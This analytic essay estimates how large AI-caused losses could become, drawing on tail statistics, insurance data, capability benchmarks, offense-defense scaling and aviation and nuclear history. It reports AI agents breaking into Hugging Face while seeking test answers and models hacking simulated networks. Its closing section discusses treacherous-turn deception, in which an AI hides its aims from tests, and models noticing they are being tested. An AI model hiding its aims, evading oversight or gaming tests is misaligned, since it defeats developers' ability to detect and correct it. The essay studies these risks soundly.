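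The choice of curve matters because curves that fit past losses about equally well can give different probabilities for larger ones. Forest fire sizes, for example, appear to follow a heavy-tailed curve over much of their range, but the frequency of larger fires may then drop off sharply. Theft losses could follow a similar pattern, since thieves can't take more than the victim holds.

More data exist for cyberattacks in general, but their tail seems to depend on what researchers measure. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed complaints to the Gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces, and found that the expected financial loss was finite, which implies a lighter tail than the one for exposed records. The difference is plausible, because a thief may be able to copy a million more records with almost no extra effort but can't steal more money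 than the victim has. Complaints to the police may also poorly represent attacks on the largest companies.

### What insurers see

Insurers need to estimate the tail before they can set a price. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an analysis by insurers and AI researchers, report good news about the frequency of incidents and bad news about their severity. From 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year, while an index of use grew by about 350 percent a year, or 4.5-fold. Over two years, the number of incidents per unit of use therefore changed by:

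(2 / 4.5)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.20

That is a fall of about 80 percent. The index combines very different kinds of incidents, and Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions.

Trout and colleagues also see "signs of thickening tails". Their first example is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements in its AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect some of the wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

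These examples show that the largest claims over chatbots have grown, but not that the tail has become heavier. According to the same analysis, incidents roughly quadrupled in two years. That alone would typically make the largest one four times as large if a = 1, and about seven times as large if a = 0.7. To show that the tail had become heavier, researchers would need evidence that large losses had become more common relative to small ones. The examples also leave out older automated systems, so they are all far smaller than Knight Capital's loss.

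The argument about shared causes is stronger. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of insured businesses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, it has a 1 percent chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much money in reserve, and each similar policy it adds increases the loss in a bad year by $1 million.

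Trout and colleagues think private insurers could provide limited cover for AI disasters that cost up to about $50 billion, and almost none above that. For comparison, they put US losses from the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a market for AI insurance, but predicting that private insurance will fail for the largest disasters doesn't obviously serve that interest.

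Insurers can sometimes price a risk even without past disasters to learn from. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers priced the risk of nuclear power remarkably well by the 1970s, with very little loss data. For AI agents, they recommend that insurers test systems directly, because claims data goes out of date quickly.

### What a clean record can rule out

A type of disaster that has never happened has no largest loss to extrapolate from. For example, no AI system is known to have killed 1,000 people in a single event by direct action since 2010. The rule of three gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with that absence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its risk is about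 3/n.

For events that happen at random at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in 17 years is e<sup>−17r</sup>. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives:

r = −ln(0.05) / 17 ≈ 3 / 17 ≈ 0.18 a year

Eypasch and colleagues gave their rule for more than 30 patients, so it is only approximate when applied to 17 years treated as separate trials. A rate of 0.18 a year means a chance of about 16 percent of at least one event in a given year, and about 83 percent over a decade. So 17 years without such a disaster can't rule out that one is more likely than not in the next ten years, though they are also consistent with a rate of zero.

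The limit is often mistaken for a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations, and recommend combining the data with everything else known about the risk. Two common mathematical ways of assuming nothing in advance give different estimates after 17 years without an event, about 5 percent and 3 percent a year.

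*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a related criticism, that the rule becomes too pessimistic when analysts combine several risks. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI disaster, none of which has happened in 17 years. Adding their ten separate limits of 0.18 gives a combined limit of 1.8 disasters a year, but applying the rule to all ten kinds as one group gives a limit of 0.18, because the group has also had no disasters in 17 years.

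The rule also assumes that the process stays the same, but AI systems have become far more capable since 2010. If only the last two years are relevant to the risk from today's agents, the upper limit is 3/2, or 1.5 disasters a year, which rules out almost nothing.

### Disasters that leave no observers

No record, however long, could include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it down. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could wipe out humanity, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

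Their main example can be restated with 1,000 planets. In a given period, each has a 50 percent chance of a huge eruption, and observers survive an eruption only 10 percent of the time. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, 450 have a fatal one and 50 have one that observers survive. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have observers, or one in 11, had an eruption. Observers who took one in 11 as the chance of an eruption would underestimate that chance by a factor of 5.5.

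Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Suppose a planet has existed for 22 periods and its inhabitants find traces of two eruptions. They compare a 50 percent chance of eruption per period with a chance of one in 11. Among planets that survive, two eruptions in 22 periods are about 15 times as probable at 50 percent as at one in 11, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues emphasise. But a planet is about 79,000 times as likely to survive all 22 periods if the chance is one in 11. Combined, these two ratios favour the lower chance by about 5,000 to one, so the observed frequency of one in 11 is a good estimate.

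People often compare the historical record to a fishing net with six-inch holes. Catching only large fish is no evidence that small fish are rare, because the net couldn't have caught small ones. Thomas replies that the net would have had the same holes whatever was in the pond, whereas observers are much less likely to exist if fatal eruptions are common.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth throughout its history. She could have seen humanity die out, so her observations are not biased, and she would estimate the rate of eruptions from their observed frequency. People on Earth know the same facts about the eruptions, so he thinks they should reach the same estimate.

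The dispute is partly philosophical. Some philosophers think that if the number of people who ever live depends on whether a disaster happens, then one's own existence, or one's place among all those people, is further evidence about the risk. Thomas rejects this but acknowledges that it is contested. Critics with different starting points still reach his conclusion. The post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that it also follows from a rival theory, under which people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers.

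Thomas has the better argument, but it is little reassurance about new technologies. He applies it to an earlier estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which supports a natural extinction rate of one in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a rate of seven in 100,000. AI has no comparable history, and if AI had carried a 10 percent risk of human extinction every year since 2010, humanity would have had a 17 percent chance of surviving to the end of 2026.

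## Would more capable AI make the worst possible harm larger?

More capable AI would probably make the worst possible harm larger, though not in every field. The worst case is likely to grow where people use AI to attack others or where one system controls many things at once, but it may shrink where most harm comes from mistakes. Nobody has measured how the largest harm that AI systems could plausibly cause or enable changes with their capability. Past cases are compatible with a slow rise, a leveling off or a jump.

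### Four effects of capability

A system does more damage if it works faster, or for longer, before anyone stops it, and a more capable system could be both fast and hard to stop. Knight Capital's router lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, so switching it off after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far slower, taking about one action every 22 seconds, but they continued for 144 times as long. Most of their actions failed, which would have stopped a program as rigid as Knight's.

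More capable AI also lets less skilled people do more harm. Grok's users needed no photo-editing skill, and one criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations. This mostly adds attackers without making the most skilled ones better. It makes the worst possible harm larger if the worst attacks had been rare because few people knew how to carry them out.

Owners may also trust a more capable system with control of more things. The US military first used Maven to find objects in drone footage, and by 2026 it was using the program's successor to rank targets for a whole campaign. But even a system with little capability can kill people if it controls something dangerous. MCAS followed simple rules, and it could push an airliner's nose down.

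On the other hand, a better system makes fewer mistakes, as Waymo's crash rates suggest, and can strengthen defence, as Hugging Face's alert software did.

Making an AI system safer can make its worst case larger, because owners use safer systems more. Suppose a company runs 4,000 driverless cars, and each year there is a 10 percent chance of a software fault that affects all of them and kills one person per 1,000 cars. Better testing cuts that chance to 1 percent, and the company expands to 400,000 cars. The yearly risk per car falls by 90 percent, but the fault would kill 400 people instead of four.

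### What capability tests show

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's length by how long it takes a person with relevant expertise, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour, however long the model takes.

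The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. That is almost five doublings in 20 months:

log<sub>2</sub>(27) ≈ 4.75 doublings

20 months / 4.75 ≈ 4.2 months per doubling

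Kinniment and colleagues put the current pace at about 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Tenfold increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

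Hacking tests are closer to actual harm. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, described how two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had spent five months building the network, which, unlike its earlier tests, contained no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

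Eight months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

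The December test was in some ways easier for the models than a real attack would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But many real networks have nobody watching them at night. And at $168 a run, an attacker could make 1,000 attempts for $168,000.

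Models do worse at ordinary work than their test scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons (the length of tasks a model can complete) extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

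### Why two rising lines don't give a harm curve

Measured AI capability and the largest financial loss have both risen, but this does not show that more capable systems would cause larger losses. The number of AI users and the money held by cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, and either could have increased the largest loss without any change in what the systems could do.

Even if capability caused all of the growth, the shape of the curve would be unknown. Suppose the worst plausible loss is $500 million when the time horizon is one hour and $6 billion when it is 27 hours. Four simple curves pass exactly through both points, and they give very different answers for a horizon of 100 hours:

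| Assumption | Worst loss at 100 hours |
|---|---|
| Each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount | $8 billion |
| Each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor | $16 billion |
| Each extra hour adds the same amount | $21 billion |
| Each extra hour multiplies the loss by the same factor | $6.4 trillion |

A fifth curve could stop at $6 billion because no victim has more to lose.

To choose between these curves, researchers would need a scale on which every step is an equal gain in ability, as every degree Celsius is an equal gain in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Without equal steps on the horizontal axis, a curve that looks gradual on one benchmark may look sudden on another.

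Past losses also set only a lower limit on the harm curve, because the curve concerns harm that could happen. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, could have done far more damage than they did.

Some of the largest harms came from systems with almost no capability. In Robodebt, for example, the Australian government applied one bad calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. Any estimate that puts the worst possible harm from simple systems near zero is therefore wrong unless it also accounts for how much those systems control.

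A better measurement would keep access fixed and vary only the model. Researchers could place weaker and stronger models in the same simulated company, with the same passwords and active defenders, and record how much money or data each model could reach. The Zero Energy test did part of this, but it measured only whether a model got in, not how much damage would have followed.

### Aircraft and explosives

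With older technologies, the size of the worst accident on record has sometimes stayed the same for decades and sometimes jumped suddenly. On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife and killed 583 people. No aviation accident has killed as many since, although airlines carried at least six times as many passengers in 2019 as in the late 1970s. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per flight had fallen from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

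Planes became larger in that time, which made the worst plausible accident deadlier. The Airbus A380 can legally carry up to 853 passengers, so a collision between two full ones could kill well over 1,000 people. Even so, the death toll of the worst actual accident did not rise. Airlines and regulators investigated each crash and changed what had caused it. After Tenerife, for example, controllers stopped using the word "take-off" except to give or cancel permission to take off.

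The flat record covers only accidents. On September 11, 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center and killed more than 2,700 people, over four times as many as died at Tenerife. Decades of work to reduce pilot error had done little to stop people from using planes as weapons.

Explosives developed very differently. For centuries, a much larger explosion required much more explosive. In 1917 a munitions ship blew up in Halifax, Canada, with the force of about 3,000 tonnes of TNT and killed nearly 2,000 people. The first nuclear test, on July 16, 1945, was about eight times as powerful. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later had killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of the year. Nuclear weapons broke the records for both the power of a single man-made explosion and the deaths it caused in 1945.

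The jump came from a new source of energy and a threshold. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes 0.9 more on average, the reaction dies out. If it causes 1.1, one split leads to about 14,000 in the hundredth round:

1.1<sup>100</sup> ≈ 14,000

The first atomic bombs did not greatly raise the number of people an air force could kill in a night. In March 1945, about 280 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. The atomic bomb let a single plane do comparable damage. Later weapons raised the limit. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested one more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the highest death toll from a single attack has not changed, although the possible harm has grown enormously.

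Whether harm from AI follows the pattern of aviation or of explosives depends on several features of each use. The first is whether anything limits the damage from a single event. A plane crash kills the people aboard and some on the ground, but an AI agent with stolen passwords can reach everything those passwords unlock. The second is whether one failure leads to others. Plane crashes are mostly independent, while copies of one model share its faults, and the agents at Hugging Face passed their discoveries to one another. The third is whether the people involved are trying to prevent harm, as airlines are, or to cause it, as attackers are.

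Nuclear weapons also depend on enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. AI has no equally scarce ingredient once a company has published a model. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the most advanced ones in the AI Security Institute's internal evaluations, and the gap later narrowed.

Self-driving cars are the closest to aviation, except for the danger that one fault could affect a whole fleet. Hacking is more like explosives because attackers choose the target and failures can spread. But no AI system is known to have increased actual damage as abruptly as fission did.

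### The case for gradual growth

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will bring gradual change. They argue that AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it, rather than while companies develop it. Organisations deploy new methods slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Most of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

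One example given of why caution makes sense is a hospital program made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It performed well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly repeating the doctor's diagnosis.

If AI is deployed slowly, small accidents should come before large ones and give regulators time to respond, as regulators did with circuit breakers after the flash crash. A sudden improvement in AI would then not cause a sudden increase in harm.

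The events of 2026 don't fit this argument well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a system can harm outsiders while it is still being developed. The US military also gave Maven a large role in targeting within a decade, even though targeting mistakes kill people. Caution about serious errors is strongest where the people who decide to use a system also suffer the consequences of its mistakes, or where a regulator can refuse permission.

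Researchers also disagree about whether AI must learn on the job. Narayanan expects systems to learn how to handle unusual cases mainly inside real organisations, which takes time. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked whether they could instead transfer skills from fields where data is plentiful. METR's latest results give Narayanan some support. Models made rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers, but when they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

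Slow adoption gives little protection against criminals. A hospital can't use a system that fails half the time, but an attacker often can. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed about 97 percent of the time.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this difference in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), a reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They say that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and that society can prepare. Programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone could download many of them. But defenders had better access to their own systems and used these programs to fix the flaws.

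Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that such transitions can be painful. In the early years of the web, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. Under their view, the worst possible harm could therefore grow for a while before defences catch up, and one very large loss could occur in that time.

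### The case for a threshold

Smooth progress in capability can produce an abrupt change in results when a task has many steps. The easier of the AI Security Institute's two networks requires 32. If an agent has the same chance of completing each step and can't retry, its chance of finishing is that number multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
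| 90% | 3% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

An improvement that looks modest when an evaluator measures single steps would take attacks on a company from almost always failing to usually succeeding. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can retry. Still, the Zero Energy results show a similar change, from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every completed run with GPT-6 Astra.

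Attacks can become much more likely to succeed without becoming much more harmful. If attacks that used to fail start to work on ordinary companies, break-ins become more common, but each does about as much damage as before. The worst possible harm jumps only if attackers' lack of skill had been protecting targets where a break-in would do far more damage, which could be true of well-defended infrastructure. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking covers models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute said its December results supported that rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

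In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue more broadly that more capable systems create risks on a larger scale. They reason that skills develop together, so a model that writes better code might also learn to copy itself to other computers. They sketch one path on which catastrophic risks last for a long time before existential ones appear, and another on which severe risks appear suddenly. They present both paths as illustrations, not forecasts.

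Harm could also increase suddenly if AI capability rises quickly, even if each step in capability adds only a little to the possible harm. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They now expect an AI system that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. If they are right, a rise in capability that once took ten years might take five or fewer, and regulators and companies would have less time to learn from small accidents.

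Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, attempted a mathematical version of the threshold argument. In the model, a quantity α, which might stand for computing power, a system's independence or the strength of an attack, varies at random. The loss is zero while α is below a threshold. Above it, the system moves to a new state, x, and the loss depends on the size of x. Perrier concludes that losses can have a heavy tail, and that limiting the chance of an extreme loss is almost the same as limiting the chance that α crosses the threshold.

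Perrier's own worked example does not support this conclusion. In it, x is proportional to the square root of α − α<sub>c</sub>. If the loss is proportional to x<sup>2</sup>, which is one of the options in the paper, then:

loss ∝ x<sup>2</sup> ∝ α − α<sub>c</sub>

The loss is close to zero just above the threshold and grows steadily as α rises, without a jump. An extreme loss therefore requires α to go far beyond the threshold, whereas the theorem assumes that the most extreme losses happen very close to it. Losses in this example have a heavy tail only if α has one. Perrier uses no data, so the paper offers a way of thinking about thresholds but no evidence that AI has one.

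Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that artificial general intelligence, however it is defined, would not be a threshold at which AI's effects on the world suddenly change. That is plausible for AI as a whole, because different obstacles prevent a theft, a car crash and a pandemic. There could still be thresholds for particular tasks, such as breaking into a hardened network.

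### How attack and defence scale

Better AI helps both attackers and defenders, so the worst case depends on which side gains more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some contests, including parts of cybersecurity, more investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Software flaws are a good example. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it:

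expected usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

More capable AI benefits attackers at first, because they find more flaws while defenders still miss many. Once both sides search almost perfectly, hardly any flaws remain. But an attacker may need only one, so defenders must become extremely thorough before they are safe.

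The result also requires defenders to keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organisations with outdated security, stresses that companies have to make the investment. If the attacker's chance of finding each flaw rises to 90 percent and the defender's stays at 10 percent, the attacker will have 81 usable flaws on average.

An attacker's speed relative to detection also matters. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who must get past several defences before being detected. Suppose there are ten defences, the timing is random and detection is on average twice as fast as the attacker. The attacker gets past each defence undetected a third of the time, and past all ten about once in 59,000 attempts. If AI makes the attacker as fast as detection, the chance rises to about one in 1,000. Defenders can respond by slowing risky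 actions, for example by limiting transfers or requiring a person's approval. The thieves who stole from Binance emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, so even a short delay on large transfers might have given staff time to react.

The balance between attack and defence differs between fields. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples included technologies, such as missiles, that probably favour the attacker even at high levels of investment. It suggests that biology could be similar, because even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one.

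The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that harm becomes more likely or more damaging when the balance between attackers and defenders shifts towards attackers, and less so when it shifts towards defenders. Which way the balance will shift is hard to predict, because research meant for defence can also help attackers. The report cites a study that found biosecurity already favours attackers and that AI may make this worse.

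Biology is a more plausible source of a very large increase in the worst possible harm than ordinary theft, because a pathogen can spread by itself and people can't be protected within days by a patch, as computers can. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical experience, and that governments can restrict these by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This is a good argument for screening, but screening protects less if AI also replaces the practical experience.

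AI could help defenders more than attackers without making the worst possible cyberattack less harmful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, including the cost of an attack, its difficulty and the extent of the damage. For example, AI could help banks block far more attacks each year while the few that succeed do more damage.

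### Good behaviour while weak

All of these arguments assume that tests and small accidents provide some warning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case without such warning, which he called a treacherous turn. A system has aims that conflict with those of its developers. It cooperates while it is weak because it understands that they would correct it or shut it down if they noticed, and it acts on its own aims only once nobody can stop it. The observed harm would stay near zero as capability rose, and the first serious incident could be the worst.

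If Bostrom is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. Suppose 10 percent of advanced systems have harmful aims. If testing exposes 80 percent of those, a system that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being harmful. If the harmful ones hide their aims so well that testing exposes only 1 percent, a system that passes still has a 9.9 percent chance of being harmful.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has argued instead that a system would have to learn to deceive, and would probably reveal its unwanted aims through clumsy attempts before it became good at hiding them. He calls this a "sordid stumble". Developers would then have time to respond, though that time may be short if capability grows quickly. Training a system to stop showing the behaviour might also only teach it to hide the behaviour better.

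Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that developers can solve the problem inside the model. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, they compare alignment research to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". They would treat AI safety more like cybersecurity, as a continuing search for particular weaknesses. Defences outside the model can work even if a system is only pretending to behave well, but a system planning a treacherous turn is by definition trying to wait until those defences are too weak to stop it.

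The agent incidents of 2026 look more like stumbles. Investigators found thousands of failed actions by the agents at Hugging Face, and Anthropic found no attempt by its own models to hide what they did. These agents were trying to get test answers and showed no sign of a long-term plan, so the incidents are evidence that current systems often misbehave openly. Newer Claude models behaved better, but this is harder to interpret because they also wrote more often that they were in a test.
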